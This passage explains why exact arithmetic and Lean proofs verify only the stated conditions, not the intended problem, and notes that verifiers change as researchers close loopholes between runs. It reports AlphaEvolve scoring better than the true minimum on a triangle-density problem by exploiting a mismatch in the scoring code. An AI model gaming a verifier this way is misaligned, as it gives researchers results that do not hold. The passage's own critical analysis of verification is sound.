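Exact arithmetic proves that a construction satisfies the conditions in the code, but not that those are the conditions the mathematicians meant. In the triangle-density problem, using fractions would have given the exact area under the straight lines, but AlphaEvolve would still have scored better than the true minimum. Exact arithmetic also would not have revealed the mismatch between the code and the printed formula for the signed convolution inequality.

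Formal proof has the same limit. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to read the statement and its definitions to see whether they express the intended problem. Reading them is usually much less work than checking the proof. For a theorem about Kakeya sets, the reader must confirm that the definition requires a line in every direction and that the theorem covers the right primes.

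Verifiers also change while people use them. Bérczi ran about ten experiments, each lasting from a few hours to two days, on each of three problems. He found that several short runs were better than one long one because he could close loopholes between them. After such a change, older certificates refer to the previous version of the problem.
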